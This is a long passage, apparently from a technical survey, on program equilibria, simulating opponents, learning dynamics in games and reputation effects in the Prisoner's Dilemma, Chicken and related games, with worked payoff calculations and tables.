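CliqueBot is fragile, but the idea behind it is very general. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. The players agree on a set of programs, one for each player. Every program checks the others' source code, plays its part if they all match the agreed ones, and otherwise punishes whoever submitted something else. As Cooper and colleagues state the theorem, program equilibria can achieve a combination of payoffs exactly when

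- the players could produce it by randomising independently, and
- it gives each player at least the minmax value.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, Row could always cooperate while Column cooperates 60% of the time, which gives Row 1.8 and Column 3.8. Row cannot do better by switching programs, because Column's program would always defect against any other program.

This range is narrower than that of the folk theorem for repeated games because the players must randomise independently. In Chicken, two drivers who share a coin toss can average 1.5 each. If they can only randomise separately, their best equal payoff is about 1.02, which they get when each swerves 23 times in 24.

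| Programs | What they can sustain |
|---|---|
| Source-code matching | Everything in Tennenholtz's theorem, but only with exact copies of the agreed programs |
| ε-grounded simulators that respond to one previous move | Cooperation in the Dilemma and some outcomes in other games, mostly with two players |
| Cooper and colleagues' simulators with shared random numbers | Every outcome in the folk theorem for repeated games, with any number of players |
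| The same simulators with separate random numbers | More than the simple simulators, but not everything in Tennenholtz's theorem |

### Why the simple simulator falls short

Oesterheld's construction can make a program from any repeated-game strategy that responds only to the opponent's last move. Grim trigger depends on a longer history of play, and Pavlov depends on both players' last moves. A program could get this information by running several simulations, but then it might never finish.

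If a program stops with probability ε = 0.1 and otherwise runs two simulations, it starts 1.8 simulations on average. Each of these starts another 1.8 on average, so the expected number of simulations grows at each level. The probability that the process ever finishes is ε/(1 − ε) = 1/9. A program that simulates each of two opponents has the same problem.

A program can sometimes sustain cooperation by simulating just one opponent, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues consider a three-player Dilemma in which each cooperator gives everyone 1 and each defector keeps 2. Copying a random opponent sustains cooperation in this game if ε is at most 1/3. Defection spreads from one program to another and so hurts the original defector, without any program having to identify it.

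In other games the punisher has to know who defected first. Suppose players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 by cooperating or keep 8 by defecting, and player 1 can punish by taking 3 from one of them and giving it to the other. If player 1's program runs player 2's and the result is a defection, player 2 may have defected first or may only have been punishing player 3, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish. Cooper and colleagues show that no way of choosing whose program to run solves this problem.

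### Sharing the random numbers

Cooper and colleagues' solution treats random numbers as an input that one program can pass to another. All the programs receive the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each then proceeds as follows:

1. It reads the list until it finds a number below ε. The count of numbers before that one is the number of earlier rounds.
2. If there are no earlier rounds, it moves at once.
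3. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on the list with the first number removed, then with the first two removed, and so on back to the first round.
4. It chooses its move in response to the whole record.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the list begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.88, 0.04. The real programs find three earlier rounds. Programs that receive the list without its first number find two, and those that receive it without its first three move at once. However many simulations a program starts, every chain of them stops at 0.04, so the process ends. The number of simulations grows so fast that the average running time is infinite if ε is small. Most of the simulations are duplicates, so storing their results reduces the average to a polynomial in 1/ε.

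Kovarik and colleagues knew of no robust approach to program equilibrium that gave a full folk theorem for more than two players. These programs give one, and they can also give each driver in Chicken a payoff of 1.5 by using the shared numbers as a coin toss.

This approach requires more coordination than the simple simulator does. If the players choose slightly different values of ε, their programs still finish, but the interaction no longer matches a repeated game. If they read different public lists, they no longer share the same randomness. The programs must also punish any program that consults private random numbers, because a private draw in a simulation may not match the draw in the real game. These requirements are still much less demanding than CliqueBot's requirement of identical code.

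### When each program simulates its own history

Without a shared list, each program can use its own list and pass it to the programs it runs. Each program then observes a complete repeated game, but the games differ between programs. For example, everyone may be punishing a defector in Row's simulation while everyone is cooperating in Column's.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who share 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves the cooperators nothing, though at most two can do this. Pirates can also hire lawyers. One lawyer has no effect, but if two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 whatever the third does. Two pirates can therefore hold the third to 9, but only if they act together.

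Suppose pirate 1 defects with probability 3/4. It might seem that the others would almost certainly notice, since they can look at many simulated rounds. But pirate 1's program can base its decision on a random number that stays the same through all the rounds in one simulated history. Each of the others then sees either constant defection, with probability 3/4, or none at all. Since their histories are independent, both hire lawyers with probability only 9/16. Pirate 1 gets

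- 11.19 on average when defecting, and
- 9.44 on average when cooperating.

The overall average is 10.75, more than the 10 from cooperating throughout. If the others punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still averages about 10.66.

Separate histories cause no problem when punishments work without coordination. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of terms that each depend on one player's move. The earlier game with player 1 as the punisher is one of these. In that game, a player who defects with probability q gains 5q and loses up to 3q from each of the other two players' punishments. Cooperation holds if ε is below 1/6, even though the two punishments may not occur at the same time.

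The longer record also helps when there are only two players. Suppose player 2 has agreed to be greedy half the time. One greedy move is then no evidence of cheating, so a simple simulator can't enforce the agreement. A program that sees many rounds can check how often player 2 is greedy.

Programs can do better still if they don't all simulate each other. In another of Cooper and colleagues' games, player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives double. A fair player 2 returns $4 of the $6, and a greedy one returns nothing. If player 1 tests player 2's program once before deciding whether to send, a program that is greedy with probability g earns (1 − g)(2 + 4g) dollars on average, which is highest at g = 1/4, as it was for the agent handling a user's money. If player 1 runs two independent tests and sends only if both show the program being fair, player 2 does best by always being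 fair. Player 1 can run two tests because player 2's program returns the money without simulating anyone.

### Every simulator has a stage

Cooper and colleagues prove that no simulator, however clever, can save the pirates without shared randomness. Their result covers programs that use the others' code only by running it, and that finish whatever moves the others make. The definition also limits which opponents a program may present to the code it runs, because otherwise it could reintroduce matching by presenting an opponent that compares source code.

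Each such program is in effect at a random stage, given by how deep its simulations go. If a program changes its behaviour only from stage t on, the others can detect the change only from stage t + 1 on. This seems to support Demski's picture better than the equivalence for joint simulation does, because the rounds arise from programs getting information about each other by running each other, whereas in joint simulation the device creates them.

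The same ordering prevents the pirates from cooperating. Let t be the latest stage that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and suppose pirate 1 defects from stage t on. Defecting in response is too weak a punishment to deter this, so the others have to hire lawyers. That works only if pirate 2 notices the defection at least 3/4 of the time, so pirate 2 must reach stage t + 1 with at least that probability. But pirate 2 could then defect from stage t + 1 on, and by the same argument pirate 1 would have to reach stage t + 2 with probability at least 3/4, which contradicts the choice of t.

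## Learning to predict and learning to be predicted

Demski's agents learn to predict each other from many smaller games, unlike the programs in a program game. Game theorists have long studied learners of this kind, mostly in games that the players actually repeat. Some of their results still hold when the rounds are only stages of reasoning, but much depends on whether a learner considers what its behavior teaches others.

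### Repetition in the players' heads

In 1951 George Brown proposed fictitious play, a method for solving games. Each player keeps a tally of the other's moves, treats the frequencies as the probabilities of the other's next move, and makes the best response to them. Both then update their tallies and repeat the process. The rounds are steps in a calculation, so nobody has to play them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any tally, so both players defect from the first round. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) notes that regret learning, in which players try to avoid wishing they had played differently, always ends in defection too.

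Chicken shows a different problem. Going straight is better if the other driver goes straight less than 1/6 of the time. Suppose each driver starts with a tally of one imagined swerve, and swerves when the two moves are equally good.

| Stage | Share of the other driver's moves that were "straight" | What both drivers do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Go straight |
| 2 | 1/2 | Swerve |
| 3 | 1/3 | Swerve |
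| 4 | 1/4 | Swerve |
| 5 | 1/5 | Swerve |
| 6 | 1/6 | Swerve |
| 7 | 1/7 | Go straight |

The drivers go straight again at stage 13 and every six stages after that. Their tallies approach 5/6 swerving, the randomised Nash equilibrium. But they always make the same move, so they crash whenever they go straight, and the average payoff over the stages is −5/6 instead of the equilibrium's 5/6. If they stop thinking at stage 7, they actually crash. A tally shows how often the other driver goes straight but not when, so neither driver notices the pattern.

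In *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990), the philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an account closer to Demski's. His players start with provisional probabilities for their own moves. Each works out which moves do better than her current mixture, given the other's current probabilities, and shifts some probability towards those moves. If the players know each other's starting probabilities and rules for adjusting them, each can work through the other's deliberation along with her own. Skyrms showed that if all this is common knowledge and the rules are suitable, deliberation can settle only at a Nash equilibrium.

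One such rule multiplies each move's probability by its expected payoff and divides by the average payoff of the current mixture. In the Dilemma, two players who each start 90% likely to cooperate are each less than 50% likely to do so after four steps.

Both methods produce an implicit repeated game, but the players don't use repeated-game strategies. Each player responds to the other's current state and never tries to change it.

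### How much teaching is worth

*If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) argued that research on multi-agent learning had conflated several distinct agendas. Demski takes from it the point that learning is hard to separate from teaching. A player's moves affect what the other player learns, so playing well partly means shaping the other's incentives, as tit-for-tat does. Much of the research avoids this difficulty by using repeated play to learn an equilibrium of the one-shot game. Demski finds this strange, since the players are in a repeated game and ignore most of what it lets them do.

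The value of teaching depends on how fast the other player learns. Suppose Column cooperates with a probability equal to its forecast of Row, and after each round moves that forecast a fraction a of the way towards Row's latest move. Once the forecast has reached 1, Row gains 2 by defecting once. The forecast then drops by a and recovers gradually as she cooperates again. A cooperating Row gets 3 times the forecast in each round, so at continuation probability p her defection costs her

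3ap + 3a(1 − a)p² + 3a(1 − a)²p³ + … = 3ap / (1 − (1 − a)p)

This is at least 2 when p ≥ 2/(2 + a). Above this threshold, defecting for longer doesn't help her, because the gain from defecting is largest when Column is sure to cooperate.

| Fraction a that the forecast moves each round | Continuation probability needed for cooperation |
|---|---|
| 1 (tit-for-tat) | 0.667 |
| 1/2 | 0.8 |
| 1/10 | 0.952 |
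| 1/100 | 0.995 |

This quantifies the earlier concern that forecasts are summaries. The more past cases a forecast averages over, the more patient Row must be to benefit from teaching. In fictitious play, the latest of n moves has a weight of only about 1/n, so teaching is almost impossible once n is large.

A myopic agent ignores the cost of lower forecasts altogether, which amounts to setting p to 0. It defects however fast Column learns.

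### Why agents built on logical inductors defect

A logical inductor can detect patterns that a tally misses, such as crashes at every sixth stage. Yet agents that use one to choose the best-looking act still defect in the Dilemma. *Logical Inductors Converge to Correlated Equilibria (Kinda)* explains why by adapting a 1997 proof about calibrated forecasters, whose 10% forecasts come true about 10% of the time. In Chicken, the argument goes like this:

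1. Group the days by Row's forecast. Because her inductor is calibrated, Column goes straight on about 5% of the days when she forecasts 5%, and on about 15% of the days when she forecasts 15%.
2. Row makes the best response to each forecast, so she goes straight only when the forecast is below 1/6.
3. Now pool all the days on which she went straight. The average of forecasts below 1/6 is itself below 1/6, so going straight was also the best response to Column's overall behaviour on those days.
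4. The same is true of the days when she swerved, and of Column's moves. Neither driver could have gained by always replacing one move with the other.

Step 4 describes a correlated equilibrium in which the pattern of days acts as the random device. The frequencies of play may not converge, but any combination of frequencies they keep returning to is a correlated equilibrium.

The pattern may arise by accident. A rich trader in Row's inductor might drive down the expected value of swerving on even days, while another does the same in Column's inductor on odd days. Each agent would then learn to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The habit would probably continue after the traders run out of money, because an agent that tries going straight on one of the other's days crashes. Each driver then averages 1.5, as they would with a coin toss. The post presents this as a plausible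 sketch, not a proof.

The main proof also assumes that an agent's own move doesn't change its forecast of the other's move. A much stronger opponent can violate this assumption. In one version of matching pennies, the weaker player gets 1 if the coins differ, 0 for two tails and 0.01 for two heads. The stronger player can work out which coin the weaker one will prefer and match it. The weaker player can fool her opponent only on the rare days when she experiments at random, so she settles on heads and gets 0.01. This is not a correlated equilibrium, since she would get 1 by switching to tails if the opponent kept playing heads. She doesn't switch because she has learned that when she plays tails, the opponent nearly always does too.

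A reader asked whether the assumption holds in any interesting case, such as the one between perfectly symmetric players. Symmetry looks like a hard case, because two copies that expect to match each other have a superrational reason to cooperate, and the argument for defection fails.

When the assumption does hold, Row does better by defecting whatever she forecasts, so more accurate forecasting can't bring about cooperation. Cooperation could come from counting the effect of today's move on tomorrow's forecasts. In the previous table, an agent with the same forecasts but a continuation probability of 0.96 would cooperate with a Column whose forecast moves a tenth of the way each round.

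Not every theory of bounded learners predicts defection. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* includes a folk theorem for agents that learn by testing hypotheses about which choices give high rewards. Two such agents can settle on any outcome, including mutual cooperation, that gives each more than it could guarantee itself with a single fixed move. Although the agents play many times, the theorem is unrelated to the folk theorems for repeated games. It applies to games in which players who are rational in the usual sense would defect. The theorem shows that some agents of this type cooperate, but it doesn't show that most would.

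### Cooperating slightly more than the other player

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* describes NicerBot, a strategy that cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate. It resembles tit-for-tat, but uses a forecast instead of the other player's previous move. Demski thought that an agent might arrive at this strategy by choosing a policy early, as he proposed for Drescher's problem, and then following that policy with the help of an inductor that has run for much longer. Unlike a myopic agent, such an agent can consider how the other player will respond to its policy.

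Suppose two NicerBots add a margin of 0.05, and each starts by giving the other a 0.6 chance of cooperating. Each then cooperates with probability 0.65. Once their forecasts rise to match, each moves to 0.7, then 0.75, and they reach 1 on the eighth step. Without the margin, they would stay at whatever level they started from.

The margin also prevents this from being an equilibrium. If Row cooperates with probability 0.95, a NicerBot still cooperates with certainty, so Row gets

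0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 5 = 3.1

In general, she can gain twice the margin by defecting just often enough to use it up. Demski acknowledged this, but thought it plausible that agents would end up fluctuating near NicerBot.

A different margin would remove the incentive to defect. If Row cooperates with probability q, Column could cooperate with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, which adds a fixed share of the gap between q and 1 instead of a fixed amount. Any defection by Row then makes Column less likely to cooperate. The ε-grounded FairBot cooperates with exactly this probability, so by the earlier calculation Row has no reason to defect as long as ε is at most 1/3. The disadvantage is that cooperation rises slowly when ε is small. Two such agents take 72 steps to get from 0.6 to 0.99 with ε at 0.05, compared with ten at 1/3. The forecasts also have to be accurate, since a forecaster that can't distinguish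 0.99 from 1 lets the other player defect 1% of the time without losing any cooperation in return.

In *Pavlov Generalizes*, Demski points out another weakness of NicerBot, which would cooperate with a rock engraved with "I cooperate". Strategies like tit-for-tat make sense only towards other agents, so they need a way to recognise agents. A Pavlov-type learner, which reacts only to how well things are going, would defect against the rock without having to recognise it. Demski also expected the results to change a great deal if the two agents chose their policies after different amounts of thinking.

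### A grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer (1993) studied players who update their beliefs by probability theory instead of following a special learning rule. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) restates Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In an infinitely repeated game, each player knows their own payoffs, sees every move, starts with beliefs about the others' strategies, and maximises expected discounted payoff. If these initial beliefs contain a grain of truth, meaning roughly that each player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, then from some point on, play looks almost like an approximate Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

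The grain of truth, the prior probability w that a learner gives to the truth, can be very small. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) cites a limit on the learner's total prediction error that is proportional to log(1/w), so reducing w from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the limit.

Finding a set of strategies that gives every player a grain of truth is much harder, because the set has to contain each player's best response to her beliefs about the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. One strategy in the set cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for ever. The others do the same, but also start defecting at a fixed round if the other player has not defected by then. Whatever a player believes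 about which of these strategies she faces, her best response is also in the set. Two players using these strategies either cooperate for ever or both defect from some round onwards.

If tit-for-tat is added to this set, the set may no longer contain every best response. If Column might be playing tit-for-tat, Row may do best to return to cooperation after a defection, which none of the original strategies does. Her best response is then missing from the strategies Column considers possible. Adding it would change Column's beliefs and so perhaps Column's best response, which might then be missing from the strategies Row considers possible. As Meulemans and colleagues explain, a solution needs a set rich enough to contain the best responses to itself.

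John Nachbar argued that there is often no reasonable set of opponents that a player can learn to predict while playing the strategy she considers best. In matching pennies, for example, suppose Row, who wins if the coins match, has a deterministic strategy that she considers best. A reasonable set of possible opponents should include the same strategy with heads and tails swapped. If Column uses that strategy, the coins never match. Row would win every round if she had learned to predict Column, so she can't have learned to.

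Nachbar's result, as Wyeth and colleagues state it, covers games in which no move is always at least as good as the others and a player can guarantee more by seeing the other's move first than by choosing a fixed move. Matching pennies meets both conditions. The Dilemma fails the first, because defecting is always better. Chicken fails the second, because a driver can guarantee 0 by swerving, and seeing the other driver's move first guarantees no more, since she would still swerve if the other went straight. The objection is therefore weakest in the Dilemma and Chicken, the two games that matter most here.

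### An oracle that can answer questions about itself

Leike and colleagues respond to Nachbar with a reflective oracle. A program can query the oracle on whether a given program, possibly one that also uses the oracle, outputs 1 with a probability above a given number. The oracle must answer correctly unless the probability equals that number, in which case it may answer at random.

The oracle's freedom to randomize avoids paradoxes. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, and then does the opposite of the answer. Any definite answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time, so neither output is more likely and the random answer is consistent. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists.

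Programs with such an oracle can compute every ordinary computable strategy, as well as best responses to beliefs about the whole set of strategies they can compute. These responses may randomise when two moves are exactly equally good, so the opponent can't simply swap heads and tails. Bayesian players of matching pennies who care little about later rounds approach the equilibrium in which each player chooses heads and tails with equal probability.

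Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper lacked a full proof for known repeated games, and they supply one. They also correct the paper's claim that every player must know the others are Bayesian.

If the players don't know the game, a grain of truth may not be enough for them to approach an equilibrium. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with dogmatic beliefs. One plays heads, heads, tails over and over, and the other always plays heads. Each thinks that departing from its routine would very probably bring a payoff of 0 forever, so neither experiments. They win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds and never approach an equilibrium. Players who use Thompson sampling explore enough to approach an equilibrium in any computable game. They pick a hypothesis at random according to their current beliefs, act as if it were true for a while, and then pick again.

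### Do these results fit agents that model each other's reasoning?

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem applies only loosely here, because their players see real moves, whereas Demski's agents mostly have forecasts of provisional decisions. Recursive joint simulation does supply a record of moves, but it may be too short to learn from. A continuation probability and a discount on the future are interchangeable for calculating payoffs, but not for learning. A discounted game that lasts forever gives the players time to learn, while a game with a 1% chance of ending after each round may well end before they have learned enough.

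Nachbar's objection fits better, at least in games like matching pennies. If Column's program can run Row's program, it can play Row's own strategy with the coins swapped. In an ordinary game, it may seem far-fetched that Column would happen to use that strategy.

The oracle in *Reflective Oracles* was designed to handle the endless regress of mutual simulation, which Demski's agents also face. No program can compute the oracle exactly. A program can approximate some reflective oracles increasingly well, but it can never determine how close it is. This process resembles an agent improving its forecasts stage by stage.

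The weak point is that all the players must use the same oracle. The players' beliefs about one another can often be consistent in several ways, and the oracle picks one for everybody. Real agents would have to achieve this coordination themselves. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify this assumption in general, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of one mind.

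These theorems also assume that the players' choices are independent given the history, so a player learns nothing about the other's move from her own. That is implausible for two copies of one program. Meulemans and colleagues instead study agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent can learn that similar agents act alike, and it chooses the action conditional on which it expects the best outcome. They prove that if these agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth, play approaches a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is the best one given its beliefs, including beliefs about how its own actions are correlated with those of others.

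Two identical agents of this kind can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Meulemans and colleagues also argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours worlds with similar agents, because one description can cover several of them. This theory suits mutual modelling better than Kalai and Lehrer's does. But the cooperation it describes is a learned form of superrationality and doesn't need the rewards and punishments of a repeated game.

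### Is there a level above the repeated game?

Demski argues that there is "no further level" above the repeated game, because a player who remembers earlier sessions is still in one long game and a player who forgets them can't learn.

JenniferRM's alternative was to pick a hunch in advance and stick to it. She compared this to watching a martial arts tournament, noticing that grapplers often win, training as a grappler and then fighting on reflex. She also gave the example of Core War, a contest between programs in which each programmer makes only one move, submitting a program that then makes many moves.

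Choosing a hunch once and for all is certainly a level above playing the game. But if the other player does the same, each player's best hunch depends on the other's, and the result is a program game with its own folk theorem. Tit-for-tat's mixed record in tournaments suggests how much a strategy's success depends on the other entrants.

Opponent shaping, which trains an agent to influence how another agent learns, is a more serious challenge to Demski's claim. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, divide these methods into two groups. Some calculate how the agent's behaviour will affect the opponent's next update. This requires assumptions about the opponent's learning rule, which become inconsistent if the opponent is doing the same. Others train the agent over many of the opponent's updates, and can repeatedly restart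 the opponent from scratch while the shaping agent keeps what it has learned.

So one-sided forgetting does make sense, because the agent that remembers can learn how to teach. It often learns extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. One example for the Dilemma table used here has these chances of cooperating:

| What happened in the previous round | Extorter's chance of cooperating |
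|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The other player's best response is to cooperate every time. The extorter then averages 3.73 a round and the other player only 1.91, which is still better than the 1 from mutual defection.

An agent that can run another's program can start an early version of the other's reasoning many times from the same point, show it a different provisional decision each time, and keep the decision that leads to the response it prefers. But the other agent may be able to do the same. If both remember what they learn from these trials, they are in a longer repeated game, as Demski said.

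### Sequence models that learn to cooperate

Weis and colleagues tested whether agents could learn to cooperate without a special mechanism for shaping. They trained small neural networks to play a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, mutual cooperation gave each player 1 point and mutual defection gave 0. If only one player defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator got −1. The networks chose each move based on the history of the current game.

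Each network played half its games against another learning network. In the other half it faced simple opponents defined by five random probabilities, one for cooperating in the first round and one for cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The networks had to work out from the moves what kind of opponent they faced.

Weis and colleagues used two training methods. The first was A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method. In the second, which they call predictive policy improvement, a network learns to predict whole games, including its own moves. It then raises the probability of moves that it predicts will lead to better results over the next 15 rounds. These networks started with 200,000 games between the simple opponents, then went through 30 phases of training with 20,000 new games in each.

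| Training | Result with both methods |
|---|---|
| Mixed opponents, not identified | Mutual cooperation |
| Mixed opponents, identified at the start of each game | Mutual defection |
| Only another learning network | Mutual defection |

To explain this, Weis and colleagues trained networks in separate steps. They first trained a network against only the simple opponents, and it learned to identify each one during the game and switch to the best response. They then froze this network and trained a new one against it, which learned extortion and earned about 0.9 a round with the predictive method and 1.25 with A2C. Finally, they trained two extorting networks against each other. Each pushed the other towards cooperation, and with the predictive method they ended up cooperating. With A2C they cooperated at first, but some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

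The cooperation therefore seems to depend on each network adapting to its opponent during the game. A network that knows its opponent from the start has no need to adapt, so the opponent gains nothing by trying to influence it.

The design also avoids Demski's dilemma about forgetting. At the start of each game, a network loses what it learned about its opponent in the previous one but keeps the behavior that training has built into its weights, so both players can forget between games and still learn over the course of training. Training is still a repeated interaction across games, though, and cooperation reached during training need not last, as the A2C networks that returned to defection show.

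These networks played real rounds and saw only each other's moves. They also cooperated even though every game had exactly 100 rounds, so backward induction should have led them to defect. Weis and colleagues chose that length because networks this small behave roughly as if the game had no fixed end. Agents that can examine each other's reasoning may be better at noticing the last round.

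## Reputation across stages of reasoning

Players can cooperate in a game with a known last round if one player is slightly unsure what kind of player the other is. A committed type follows one fixed strategy regardless of its payoff. An ordinary player, who chooses moves for their payoffs, can imitate a committed type and often benefits from doing so, even when the other player thinks committed types are rare. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) defines a player's reputation as her opponents' belief about her type.

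The standard theory of reputation assumes that the rounds actually take place and that a player's type never changes. Neither assumption clearly holds when the rounds are stages of an agent's unfinished reasoning.

### A small chance of tit-for-tat

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) studies a repeated Prisoners' Dilemma in which both players know the number of rounds and sum their payoffs across rounds. Column assigns a small probability q to Row being able to play only tit-for-tat.

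If an ordinary Row defects against a Column that has just cooperated, she reveals that she is not the tit-for-tat player, who never does this. Backward induction then applies, and both players defect until the end. So Row has a reason to keep imitating tit-for-tat while many rounds remain.

Column also has a reason to cooperate. It can cooperate until Row first defects and defect from then on. Compared with constant mutual defection, Column loses at most 1 point under this plan if Row is ordinary and gains 2 points a round if she is the tit-for-tat player. With 1,000 rounds left and q at 1%, the plan earns Column at least 19 more points on average.

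With the payoffs used here, their argument shows that an ordinary Row is certain to imitate tit-for-tat as long as more than 2 + 6/q rounds remain, which is 602 rounds when q is 1% and 62 when it is 10%. Column may still defect occasionally, but the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game, so nearly every round of a long enough game is cooperative. These limits are loose. In one example, the formula allows for defection in the last ten rounds even if Column is certain that Row plays tit-for-tat, but Column would actually defect only in the last round.

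The result depends on which committed type Column thinks Row might be. A small chance that Row always cooperates would change nothing, since Column would defect against her. Kreps and colleagues also considered types whose payoffs make them prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a cooperator. If each player thinks the other might be this type, cooperation can last until near the end, but it need not. If only one player thinks this, both defect throughout.

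As Wolitzky explains, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showed in 1986 that almost any outcome better for everyone than a one-shot equilibrium can be an equilibrium of a long finite game, if the theorist can choose the committed types. This brings back the indeterminacy of the folk theorem.

### A stubborn driver

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, found a case in which the other possible types don't matter. One long-lived player faces a series of opponents who each play once, after seeing all the earlier rounds. The players move simultaneously, and there is a single move to which the long-lived player would most like to commit herself. If the opponents give any positive probability to a type that always makes this move, then a patient enough player gets almost as much in every Nash equilibrium as she would by publicly committing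 to it.

In Chicken, Row's best commitment is to go straight, which gives her 3 per round if her opponents swerve. Suppose she meets a new Column in each round, and the first Column assigns a 1% probability to her being a stubborn type that always goes straight. As in the earlier Chicken examples, a Column that expects her to go straight with probability s swerves if s is above 1/6.

Suppose Row does go straight. The stubborn type was certain to do so, and Bayes' rule gives

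new belief in the stubborn type = old belief / s

If a Column also went straight, it must have thought s was at most 1/6. The crash therefore raises the belief at least sixfold, from 1% to at least 6%, and a second crash raises it to at least 36%. Every later Column expects Row to go straight with a probability of at least 36%, so it swerves.

Row can therefore go straight in every round and crash at most twice. In the worst case, both crashes come at the start, and her average per round is

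−10 × (1 − p²) + 3 × p² = 13p² − 10

She gets at least this much in every equilibrium, because she could otherwise switch to this plan. The table lists this guaranteed minimum for other initial beliefs.

| Initial belief in the stubborn type | Most crashes possible | Row's guaranteed average at p = 0.9 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1.70 | 2.87 |
| 1% | 2 | 0.53 | 2.74 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 0 | 2.61 |
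| One in a million | 7 | 0 | 2.12 |

Row can always get 0 by swerving, so the guarantee never falls below 0. Without the stubborn type, there is an equilibrium at any p in which Row always swerves and gets 0. *Reputation* (Manea, 2016) gives the general rule for the number of surprises. Here, that number is the logarithm of the initial belief divided by the logarithm of 1/6, rounded down.

Columns can swerve without becoming convinced that Row is stubborn. If they expect an ordinary Row to go straight, as a stubborn one would, they swerve from the start, and the probability they assign to Row being stubborn stays at 1%.

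In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem guarantees Row no more than the payoff of 1 she can get anyway. An opponent who plays only once defects whatever Row's reputation is, so the best fixed move she could commit to is defection. Cooperation in the 1982 model requires a Column who is still playing when Row retaliates.

### Opponents who are patient too

A patient Column may refuse to give in to a stubborn-looking Row because it fears being punished later for doing so. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, gives an example in which both players want the same outcome, which pays Row 10, but Column makes the wrong move in every twentieth round, so Row averages only 9.5. Column thinks there is a 10% chance that Row is neither the normal nor the committed type but a third type, who would punish it forever for making the right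 move in that round. Row can't show that she isn't this third type, because all the types behave alike until someone departs from the pattern. If she departs from it herself, she also shows that she isn't the committed type.

This fear disappears if the committed type's move already holds Column to its minmax value, since nothing worse can then happen to Column. Schmidt calls games with this property games of conflicting interests. Chicken is one, because Column gets its minmax value of 0 when it swerves for a stubborn Row. Schmidt proved that in such games Row can secure nearly her commitment payoff against a long-lived Column, but only if she is much more patient than Column.

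When players are equally patient, reputation can fail even when it would help both of them. Thomas and Cripps (1997), in *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games*, showed that a player who might be committed to the best move for everyone can still get close to her minmax payoff. In Wolitzky's version, both players get 1 if they choose the same good move and 0 otherwise, and each might be committed to that move, but in some equilibria both get almost nothing.

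This is because a patient Column needs only a slight threat of later punishment to keep holding out, so Row's good behaviour hardly surprises it. Suppose p is 0.99 and Column expects the good move with 99% probability each round. Seeing that move divides Column's belief by 0.99 instead of by 1/6, so the belief rises by only about 1%. Column could hold out for as many as 458 rounds before its belief reached certainty, while the game lasts 100 rounds on average. As p rises, the game gets longer, but so does the time Row needs to build her reputation.

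Chicken also avoids this problem, as long as only Row's type is uncertain. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, proved that reputation works between equally patient players if the committed move gives Row the best payoff she could hope for and Column its minmax value. The Chicken table meets this condition, with 3 for Row and 0 for Column. An ordinary Row gives in only if that brings her about as much as staying stubborn would. When staying stubborn would bring her close to 3 a round, any outcome that gives her about as much leaves Column with close to 0. Column's later payoffs therefore can't make up for many crashes, however patient Column is. The result also requires the combined probability of all other unusual types to be low.

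If each driver might be stubborn, they can't both get 3. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer conjecture that the players then fight a war of attrition until one reveals that she is ordinary. In Chicken, both would keep going straight until then, and each would gain by convincing the other sooner that she is stubborn. The same incentive is behind commitment races.

### Observers who see only signals

Row's opponents have so far seen every move she made. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied opponents who see only a noisy signal of each move, and any signal can follow any move. In their example, the long-lived player gets 2 a round if her opponents trust her to make one move, but she always gains 1 by making the other instead.

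Once she has a strong reputation, a single bad signal hardly changes what her opponents expect, so she occasionally lapses. Each lapse does her almost no harm, but the bad signals accumulate until her opponents are practically certain that she is ordinary. Her average payoff can still be high, because a discounted average depends mostly on the early rounds. When opponents see her moves exactly, a single lapse can expose her, and fear of this can preserve her reputation forever.

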